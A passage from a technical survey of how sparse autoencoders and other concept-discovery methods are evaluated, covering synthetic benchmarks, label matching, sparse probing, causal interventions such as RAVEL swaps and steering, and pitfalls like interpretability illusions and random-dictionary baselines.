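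A-SAE's success also shows that, in these models, a single latent can nearly always detect an object. If every method had scored low, it would have been hard to tell whether the methods had failed or the vision models didn't represent each object along a single direction. In practice, however, evaluators don't know how many latents to use. Klotz and colleagues also point out that the collages lack visual richness, which may limit what we can learn from them about larger SAEs.

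Fel and colleagues also used ordinary image classifiers as a partial answer key. The last layer of a classifier has one direction for each class, and the class's score depends on how far the activations point in that direction. They took the cosine between each class direction and the closest direction in the dictionary, then averaged over the classes. For ConvNeXt, TopK scored about 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 latents. A relaxed version of A-SAE, which lets directions deviate somewhat from the averages, scored 0.12 with 512 latents and 0.56 with 32,000.

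The classifier certainly uses these directions, whereas it may not use the objects in a collage. But a low cosine isn't necessarily a failure. To separate huskies from wolves, a classifier needs a direction that emphasises their differences, while a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of huskies must also include what the two animals have in common.

### Does failure on artificial data matter?

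The main objection to artificial tests is that their results apply to real models only if those models resemble the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept much of this. In their data, every feature is a single direction, which may not be true of concepts such as the days of the week in real models. They don't know how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them, and they warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

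They reply that the test sets a minimum standard. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and the artificial data is built so that this is true. If a method fails on this data, there is little reason to expect it to succeed where the assumption may be false. The result also rules out the explanation that SAEs fail on language models only because the assumption does not hold there.

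This is a good reply, but it works only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. The data of Korznikov and colleagues are easier in that the features are independent, but they may be harder in that the features are so crowded. A trained network might also arrange its features so that those that often fire together interfere less, which doesn't happen when directions are random. SynthSAEBench is less crowded, with noise from other active features of about a fifth of a feature's strength. But its dictionaries have too few latents for all the features, which encourages a latent to mix several of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably consider this part of the problem that SAEs need to solve, but it means that the test isn't simply an easy case.

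If SAEs behave similarly on artificial and real data, that is some evidence that the two kinds of data are alike in the ways that matter. In SynthSAEBench, as in language models, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well despite reconstructing activations poorly, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally, and SAEs do worse than classifiers trained with labels. However, researchers already knew of these patterns in real models when they built the benchmark. The evidence would be stronger if researchers first saw a failure in the benchmark and then found it in a real model.

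Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure, because the data may lack whatever makes real activations difficult. When Korznikov and colleagues changed only how often each feature fired in their data, the share of features that TopK recovered fell from 99.9% to 43%.

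## Matching discovered concepts to human labels

Unlike artificial data, labelled photographs and texts let an evaluator test a method on real activations, but only for concepts that somebody chose to label. If a latent fires on most of the photographs labelled "striped belly" and on few others, this is evidence that the latent corresponds to a factor in the data.

Vision researchers compared single neurons with labels before they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with regions that people have outlined and named. The neuron gets the name whose regions overlap most with its own. The outlines come from Broden, which combines four image datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, scenes, colours and textures.

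The name a neuron gets depends on which labelled images the evaluator uses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two different datasets from Broden. Of these neurons, 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. The name from one dataset usually scored below Network Dissection's cutoff in the other, so most of these neurons probably weren't responding to both concepts. The researchers suspect that the names differ because the datasets contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

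### Matching a label to one latent or several

Klotz and colleagues match labels to the latents of SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The labels apply to whole images and come from two collections. CUB has photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They count a latent as on whenever its strength is above zero. For each label, the simplest method computes every latent's F1 score as a detector of that label and picks the latent with the highest score.

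However, a concept may not have its own latent. An SAE can split it among several latents, or more specific latents can absorb part of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such absorption in SAEs trained on images. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each label to a small group of latents and count the concept as present if any latent in the group fires.

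Suppose that four of ten photographs show a striped belly:

| | Striped bellies found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | The other 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| A latent that always fires | 4 of 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Klotz and colleagues find such groups with a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

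1. Start with all the images that have the label.
2. Choose the latent that best matches these images. The recommended setting gives precision more weight than recall, because other latents can find the images that this one misses.
3. Cross off the images on which the chosen latent fires, and choose the next latent to match those that remain.
4. Stop when another latent would not raise the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

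In the example, the procedure chooses A first because A makes no mistakes, and then B because it covers the two photographs that remain. Crossing off covered images is important because a third latent that fires on exactly the same photographs as A would have a higher F1 score than B but would add nothing to A.

Klotz and colleagues' formula for the final score appears to join the latents by AND, so the concept counts as present only when every latent in the group fires. A and B would then score 0, because they never fire together. The algorithm joins latents by OR, which also fits the finding that groups score higher than single latents.

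As the last row of the table shows, a latent that fires on every photograph scores as well as B, so a raw F1 score needs a baseline. Larger dictionaries also have more latents that could match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore compute the matching score of an untrained, randomly weighted SAE of the same size and subtract it from the trained SAE's score. The untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Subtracting it removes the average benefit of having more latents to choose from, but some of the chosen latents may still match by chance.

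After this correction, groups did better than single latents for all four types of SAE tested. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents, the step-by-step procedure scored 0.34 on COCO, while grouping the ten latents with the highest individual F1 scores gave only 0.08. But every SAE scored well below logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the labels on CLIP's own activations. CLIP's activations therefore contain information about the labelled concepts that no small group of latents captured.

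### When the label is at fault

A low score can result from a problem with the labels. For "orange upperparts", Klotz and colleagues looked at the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched group of latents. All four showed orange birds, but in three the orange was on the underparts, so they counted as errors. The latents had apparently captured "orange" without the location. For "striped breast", at least one photograph counted as an error did show a striped breast but was mislabeled.

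Other labels describe things that are too rare or too hard to detect. None of the top four photographs for "purple underparts" showed any, probably because the SAE had seen very few examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a vision model's activations and found that many labelled concepts were harder to learn than the scenes people use them to explain. For instance, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a classifier trained with the labels can't detect a concept, a low matching score is weak evidence against the dictionary. Evaluators should therefore compare the matching score with the classifier's score for each label, as well as on average.

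### Editing one attribute at a time

A good match can also be misleading, because a latent may respond to something that usually appears with the labelled concept. In one SAE, the strongest examples for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball, so the latent may well have been responding to tennis. To test for this problem, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in only one labelled attribute.

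For the first set, synCUB, the researchers gave an image editor, Flux 2, a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute. They told it to change only that attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. For the second set, synCOCO, the editor removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects, because additions such as a car in a dining room would look unrealistic.

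They then check whether the matched latents respond. Let $g_a(x)$ be 1 if any latent matched to attribute $a$ fires on image $x$, and 0 otherwise. If an edit turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$ by replacing attribute $r$ with attribute $a$, the two responses are

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = g_a(\hat{x}) - g_a(x), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = g_r(\hat{x}) - g_r(x)$$

With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for their averages over all pairs, the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score is

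$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the editor changes ten solid bellies to striped ones. The "striped" latents switch on in six pairs, switch off in one and stay the same in three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. The "solid" latents switch off in four pairs and stay the same in six, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.4. The score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable.

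If the "sports ball" latent really responds to tennis courts, it will stay on when the ball disappears and contribute 0. This makes the test much harder to pass by correlation alone, but like an intruder test, it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses the latent.

The test depends on the quality of the edits. The researchers kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs for synCUB and 2,534 of 9,000 for synCOCO. They first used a classifier to flag suspicious pairs, but people then rejected 36% of the synCOCO pairs that had passed it, mostly because part of the object was still there. People checked every pair in the final synCOCO set, but not every synCUB pair that had passed the classifier. A blind check of a sample suggests that about 10% of those synCUB pairs are faulty.

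An edit might also affect latents that it shouldn't. On average, latents matched to unedited attributes changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is high if the evaluator wants each latent to respond to only one attribute. Some of these changes may be due to imperfect edits or to latents shared by related attributes, such as a "yellow" latent that matches both "yellow head" and "yellow throat".

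Some concepts can't easily be edited this way. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, give the example of "open water" in a satellite image. Removing the water means replacing most of the image, and it is unclear what should replace it. They used generated image pairs to help a language model describe concepts. The pairs worked slightly better than random contrasting images for faces, where glasses and hats are easy to remove, but worse for satellite images and tissue samples.

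### Better matches but weaker responses

Matching scores can improve while responses to edits get worse. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for CUB, the matching score improved as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore, which measures responses to edits, peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Choosing a dictionary by its matching score would have meant choosing one whose latents responded poorly to the attributes they matched.

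The problem was less severe in other cases. With DINOv2, the drop was smaller for groups of latents, though still sharp for single ones. On CUB with CLIP, the two scores were positively correlated for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. On COCO, however, the matching score barely predicted how groups of latents would respond to edits, and the two scores were negatively correlated for single latents.

One possible explanation is that a larger dictionary has more latents that match a label by chance or because of the background in its images. The untrained baseline lowers the matching score to allow for this, but it doesn't change which latents the evaluator tests on the edited images. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, but that advice may apply only to small datasets. On CUB, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed new photographs less well, which suggests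 there were too few photographs to train them properly.

### Sparse probing in language models

For language models, researchers usually compare latents with human labels through sparse probing, which means predicting a label from one latent or a small number of them. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activations at one layer on the last token, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn these into latents. They then chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

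If the latents are the concepts that the model uses, they should make it easier to learn a label, especially from few or poor examples. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly. They selected whichever method did best on separate validation data, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved the test results. Picking the best SAE probe on the test data would have favoured SAEs, because there were several to choose from.

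Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would not improve a practitioner's results on average. With plenty of balanced data, the validation step chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were few or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, they did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations.

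An earlier study by Bricken and other Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that also uses the whole text, by learning which tokens to focus on, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

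These results date from February 2025 and apply to the SAEs available then. They don't show that the latents fail to track concepts. An SAE's reconstruction loses some information, so a probe on the original activations has an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might help only a little. Probes on single latents give better evidence of whether a particular latent tracks a concept.

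One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase for "living room". The latent tracks an English phrase, but an evaluator with only English labels would have credited it with the concept of a living room.

Labels can also expose a bad description. A latent that a language model had described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUC of 0.989. But a latent can also score well on a label without having that meaning. A latent for strings of numbers did fairly well (0.782) at identifying headlines from the Obama years, and one that fires mostly on punctuation scored 0.82 at separating AI-written from human text, in a dataset where the AI texts were more likely to end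 with a full stop. Evaluators therefore need to look at what a matched latent fires on before they accept the label as its name.

A latent may disagree with a human label because the label is wrong. Another latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a grammar dataset, labels as correct. Three language models rechecked 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, although an earlier check by people had found only 13% disagreement. On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the language models much more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels.

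### One word with two meanings

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that mark whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the word's meaning is the same in exactly half of the pairs. "Space", for example, means one thing in a sentence about astronauts and another in "the space between his teeth". For each sentence, the researchers find the latent that activates most strongly on the shared word. This should be the same latent in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and a different one if it isn't.

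One evaluation compares the strongest latents for two uses of a word, treats a match as a prediction that the meanings are the same, and computes F1. It also reports specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs for which the strongest latents differ. Specificity is useless alone, because a dictionary that picks latents at random almost never picks the same one twice and so gets a near-perfect score. F1 isn't enough alone either, because half of the pairs have the same meaning, so a dictionary that used the same latent for all senses of a word would score 0.67 without separating any meanings.

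On SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, the original ReLU type had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had designed the newer types to reconstruct better at a given sparsity. This ranking may not hold more widely, because the TopK SAEs had 96 to 384 active latents, which is a lot for a 768-dimensional layer, and the researchers trained the SAEs mainly on sentences from the same source as the test. Minegishi and colleagues also warn that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

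The labels also impose one way of dividing up meanings. In the test, "space" has the same meaning in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". A dictionary with one latent for clearings and another for narrow gaps would score lower, even though the distinction is sensible.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

The main objection to all these tests is that they can't validate a concept that nobody labelled. With 312 attributes and at most three latents for each, the CUB labels can match at most 936 latents, which leaves at least 3,160 unmatched in a dictionary of 4,096. Those could all be excellent or all be meaningless without changing the matching score. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled concepts can't be matched, and suggest that some of the remaining latents capture backgrounds or low-level visual properties that matter to the model.

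Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that tests with known concepts miss the strength of SAEs, which is finding concepts nobody specified in advance. In the studies where SAEs did badly, including that of Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers chose a concept first and then tried to detect it or make a model produce text about it. Many other methods also do this well. SAEs did well when researchers used them to find the concepts. In one such study, researchers looked for what makes people click on news headlines. In another, they examined a model that had just written the first line of a rhyming couplet and found an active latent for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line.

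Peng and colleagues add that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery than in detection. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can test this by labeling which headlines are about protests. The idea can be right even if the latent misses half of those headlines and would therefore make a bad detector.

There isn't much evidence for this yet. The argument relies mainly on two positive studies, and the five researchers who made it also wrote the one about headlines. In that study, the SAE's hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could make some of the same discoveries as SAEs. A logistic regression probe on the activations also revealed the faulty grammar labels and the link between AI text and punctuation.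 They concede that such a probe finds only one broad pattern, while an SAE can break it into several. The probe also needed labels, so it isn't a full substitute for discovering concepts without them.

A successful discovery also doesn't show that the latent is real in the sense of the four claims. If headlines about protests do get more clicks, that is a fact about readers, and it would be true even if the latent fired on protests only by accident or the model didn't use it. Checking discoveries also can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed, whereas a fixed list of labels can.

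Comparing latents with existing labels can miss concepts that nobody had thought to label. Evaluators can partly solve this problem by collecting labels after discovery. They can write a description of an unlabelled latent, ask people to mark where the description applies in a new random sample, and compute the latent's F1 score against those marks. This method requires new labels for every latent and works only for concepts that people can describe.

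### Supervised models as a partial check

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose comparing SAEs with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a set of concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In the supervised kind, people choose and label the concepts. Training gives each one a direction in the activations, and Rocchi and colleagues check whether a few of the SAE's directions can be added together to reproduce it:

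$$v_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is the supervised model's direction for concept $i$, $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, and most of the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ should be zero. The SAE doesn't have to recover every supervised concept, and it may contain many others, but if it recovers none, Rocchi and colleagues would doubt the whole dictionary.

This avoids penalising an SAE for its extra latents, but gives no evidence that those latents are any good. The measures also conflict. For a TopK SAE trained on a bird classifier's activations, a linear combination of latents predicted the supervised model's concept scores well ($R^2$ of 0.96). But when the researchers paired each latent with the supervised concept it correlated with most, the 20 strongest latents on an image rarely corresponded to the 20 strongest concepts (F1 of 0.09). Coverage, the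 share of the supervised directions that the SAE's directions can reproduce, was higher for a random dictionary than for a trained one, so Rocchi and colleagues advise against using any of the measures alone.

More basically, the supervised model may not have learned the concepts either. Alshami and colleagues tested six concept bottleneck models on birds. Five of the models predicted the labelled concepts with 95% to 96% accuracy. But when shown synthetic images of birds with one attribute that is unusual for the species, the models detected that attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance. They had probably learned which attributes go with each species, so they would label anything resembling a cardinal as red.

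If so, the supervised direction for "red" is partly a direction for cardinals and other red species. An SAE with a latent for the colour alone could match that direction less well than an SAE whose latent mixes colour with species. Evaluators could therefore test a supervised model on edited images before using it as a reference, and keep only the concepts for which it responds correctly.

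## Changing a concept inside the model to see whether the model uses it

Even a latent that matches a human label perfectly may track something the model hardly uses, such as the asphalt in photographs of police vans. To find out whether the model relies on the latent, an evaluator has to change the latent and see how the output changes. Editing the photographs wouldn't show this, because removing the asphalt also changes everything else the model computes from it.

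### Removing, adding and swapping

The evaluator runs the model up to the layer in question, uses the SAE to encode the activations $x$ as latent strengths $z$, and changes some of these to new values $z'$. The model then continues from the edited activations:

$$x' = x + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

Latents whose strength doesn't change drop out of the sum, and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. Some evaluators instead give the model the decoder's output for $z'$. This discards whatever the SAE missed, so the model's behaviour may change even if no latent changes.

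Removing a latent means setting its value to zero on inputs where it is active, which tests whether a behaviour depends on it. Adding a latent, also called steering, means setting it to a high value, often on inputs where it would be off, which tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Swapping a latent means giving it the value it has on another input.

In every case, the evaluator needs to measure whether the intended behaviour changes and whether everything else stays the same. An edit that makes the model produce nonsense also changes the intended behaviour, so that change alone is weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

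### Removal tests for images and text

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's ranking of concepts on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They cut each photograph into segments, assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples, and removed the concepts one by one, starting with the most important. After they had removed five, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. They also removed concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance, to check whether the drop in accuracy depended on which concepts were missing, not just on how much of the photograph was missing. These comparisons don't fully control for size, since important concepts may also cover more of the photograph.

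They also tested whether the important concepts were enough for the classifier to recognize a class. For each class, they placed examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Basketball jerseys alone seemed to be enough for the classifier to predict "basketball".

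Both tests change the image, so they show that the classifier depends on certain image regions, which is weaker than showing that it depends on a particular pattern in its activations. The removal test also records only that the classifier lost the right answer, not which label replaced it. If the classifier labels a police van without its logo a "minivan", it was probably using the logo to recognise police vans. If it labels the van a "toaster", the edit may have ruined the photograph.

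For text, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, edited the activations directly. Their method sorts token activations into groups and uses each group's average as the concept's direction $v$. They removed this direction from the activation $h$ that determines the model's answer,

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For the classifier RoBERTa on news topics, the change was 0.73 with their concepts and 0.72 with those from each of two older clustering methods. A large change is hard to interpret by itself, however. Since $v$ is an average of activations, $h$ probably points partly along it already, and removing it may delete much more than the concept.

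### Changing the country but not the language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures both the intended effect and the side effects. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose that an evaluator has picked out some latents that seem to represent a city's country. The test then goes as follows:

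1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of these latents at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", but give the latents at "Paris" their values from Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The Cause score is the share of questions about the country for which the answer changes to the other city's country. The Isolation score is the share of questions about another attribute for which the answer stays right, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

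$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

This average can hide large differences, as some invented figures show:

| | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong edit with many side effects | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Moderate edit with few side effects | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| No edit | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first edit might be better for finding which latents encode the country, while the second would be better for correcting a single fact.

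In a sparse autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained on activations from Llama 2 7B, the latents for a city's country had a Cause score of 70% and an Isolation score of 40%. The latents for latitude scored 17% and 92%, respectively. Both pairs of scores average about 55%.

Llama 2 7B answered about 95% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so leaving the model unedited would score about 48%, or slightly more if some pairs share an attribute. Across all five types of entity, the SAE scored 48.6% on entities not used to fit it. Replacing the entire activation scored 40.5%, and the best method, which searches for directions by training on the swaps themselves, scored 60.1%. The SAE was therefore hardly better than no edit, which a comparison with full replacement alone would not show.

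The choice of latents may have been part of the problem. Huang and colleagues chose latents from which a simple classifier could predict the attribute, but the model needn't use those latents. In their version of the test for SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues instead train a mask to choose which latents to swap, so that the swap makes the intended change without side effects. They test only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. SAEs on Gemma 2 2B can then score above 0.7, and a method that also learns its own directions scores 0.87. But the score now depends on the mask as well as the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary whose directions were kept near their random starting values scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one.

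Poor isolation can have causes other than the dictionary. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. The model may not store a city's country separately from its language. It's also debatable whether the language should stay the same when the country is changed. If Paris were in Japan, people there might well speak Japanese, so a model that makes this inference would get a lower score for it.

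### A yardstick for one known task

A low score is easier to interpret if we know how well a good dictionary could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for a task that researchers already understood. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John sat down, and John handed the book to", the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that do this and the information they use: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

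They made one feature for each possible value of each attribute. The feature for "Mary" as the single name is the average activation on sentences where Mary has that role, minus the average over all sentences. Replacing Mary with Anna then takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$x' = x - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}$$

For comparison, the researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Anna in it and copied the whole activation into the original run. Editing with the supervised features produced the same next word as copying the whole activation in more than 80% of cases. The activations therefore contain separate features for these attributes, and an SAE that can't edit the attributes has missed some of those features.

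The test does not assume that any latent stands for a name, because an SAE might reasonably divide up the information in another way. For each sentence, a program picks a limited number of latents to remove from the original activation or add from the reference one, to bring the result as close as possible to the reference. In SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name. In SAEs trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

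With enough latents, an edit amounts to replacing the whole activation, which would work with any dictionary. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. Each latent's share is

$$w_i = \frac{(z_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2}$$

and the shares add up to 1. Edits with the web-text SAEs sometimes removed a total share close to 1, so they had thrown away nearly everything the SAE had found in the sentence. These SAEs did no better than task-specific ones whose directions were frozen at random values. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, though, and some of the web-text ones reconstructed the activations poorly, so better training might narrow the gap.

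The same set-up can also check labels. When the program could use only latents that matched the relevant attribute well by F1 score, edits with the task-specific SAEs worked nearly as well as before. This is evidence that the labels describe both when the latents fire and what they do in the model.

An SAE can also miss a feature that the model clearly uses. In one part of GPT-2, the name that appears once and the name that is repeated both affect the answer, but the SAEs learned many latents for the first and few for the second. The supervised features for the repeated name were slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the features for the name that appears once, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. Training rewards an SAE for reproducing large parts of the activation, whether or not they matter more to the model.

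The main drawback of this yardstick is that someone has to understand the task first, and people rarely have that understanding for the concepts they hope to discover.

### Scoring a description by the latent's effects

Most description scores test only which inputs activate a latent. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a description fits the latent's effect on the output. One latent in the paper activates on text about competition in business and finance, and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A description based only on the inputs would omit the connection to war.

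They have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while holding the latent at a high value. They run each prompt at four strengths, which produces 12 short texts. They do the same for two random latents, and GPT-4o mini then picks the set of texts that best fits the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They set the strengths so that every latent changes the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts. Otherwise, some latents would be easier to recognise just because their edits were stronger.

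For SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running total that every layer reads and adds to), descriptions written from activating examples passed 49% of the time. Descriptions written from the tokens that the latent's direction promotes passed 57% of the time, without needing any activating examples. The descriptions from activating examples did better on a test of inputs, and combining both kinds of evidence gave the best overall results.

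Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. It is also rather easy because, as in an intruder test with random intruders, the alternatives tend to be unrelated to the right answer. The description "building materials" could pass when the other texts are about cooking and law, even if the latent promotes only words for stone.

More recently, Liu and colleagues compared what activates a latent with what it promotes, using 215 latents for which they had good descriptions of both. The two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. Most of these pairs were still related. For example, one latent responds to "tourism" and promotes destinations like Malibu and Kauai. Only 7% had no clear connection. One of those latents responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A description of a latent's inputs therefore often doesn't fully explain what the latent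 does, but it usually identifies the right subject.

### Edits that go too far

Huang and colleagues point out that most possible edits set activations to values that no input would produce. Suppose a latent never exceeds 10 in ordinary text. Setting it to 80 might make the model repeat one word endlessly, which reveals little about what the latent does at 5.

Swaps are safer because each value comes from a real input, but the combination of values can still be new. For example, ordinary text is unlikely to produce a representation that combines Tokyo's country with everything else about Paris. When steering, evaluators can keep the latent within the range it reaches without intervention and compare the result with equally strong edits to random latents.

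### Effects spread over many latents

A concept may depend on several latents at once. Suppose five latents each add 2 points to the score for "meters", and the model answers "meters" if the total is above 5. With all five active, the total is 10. Removing one lowers it to 8, so the answer stays the same and the latent looks unused. On another input, where all five are off, setting that same latent to three times its usual strength adds 6 points and produces "meters", so the latent seems to control the answer alone.

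Recording the probability of "meters" as well as the answer would reveal the small effect of the removal. Karvonen and colleagues think setting latents to zero is a stricter test than steering, because a concept's influence disappears completely only if the evaluator has found all its latents. They built two benchmarks on this idea, but both later failed an audit.

The rest of the model can also compensate when a researcher removes a latent. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive parts of a model can take over when a researcher disables another part. If removing a latent has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

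### Steering along a path the model doesn't normally use

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when someone swaps activations between two inputs along a single direction. That direction may be a mixture of two others. Activations along the first differ between the inputs but have no effect on the output. Activations along the second could change the output but are the same for both inputs, so the model doesn't normally use them to tell the inputs apart.

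Take an activation with just two numbers, $(-1, 0)$ for Paris and $(1, 0)$ for Tokyo. Later layers ignore the first number, and a 1 in second place would push the model towards answering "Japan". Since the second number is 0 for both cities, the model must be getting their countries from somewhere else. Now swap along the direction halfway between the two, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$. Paris is at $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction and Tokyo at $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$ to Paris:

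$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0, 1)$$

The model now answers "Japan", and it looks as if the evaluator has found where it stores the country.

Replacing the whole activation exposes the mistake. Paris then gets Tokyo's $(1, 0)$, the second number is still 0, and the answer doesn't change. If swapping one direction works much better than swapping everything, the evaluator should be suspicious. The evaluator can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. Here that leaves $(0, 1)$, and the two cities don't differ in that direction, so the effect disappears.

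Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. A direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can edit a fact at layers that don't seem to store it. Alternatively, such a layer might really represent the concept twice, with effects that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every layer of this kind between two parts of the model that exchange the information.

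They also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded the order of the names and passed further checks, and they expect the illusion to be rarer there. A single SAE latent is probably less prone to the illusion than a direction found by searching for an effect on the output, because SAE training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. The risk returns when someone uses a mask to select, from thousands of latents, whichever combination changes the answer.

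## Comparing with random baselines and repeated runs

Someone who can choose freely from thousands of latents may find a combination that changes the model's answer even if the latents' directions are random. An evaluator can check for this by building a dictionary with random directions and running the same test on it. This is a null test, meaning that the usual score is computed in a case where what it should detect can't be present. If the score stays high, it isn't measuring what it should.

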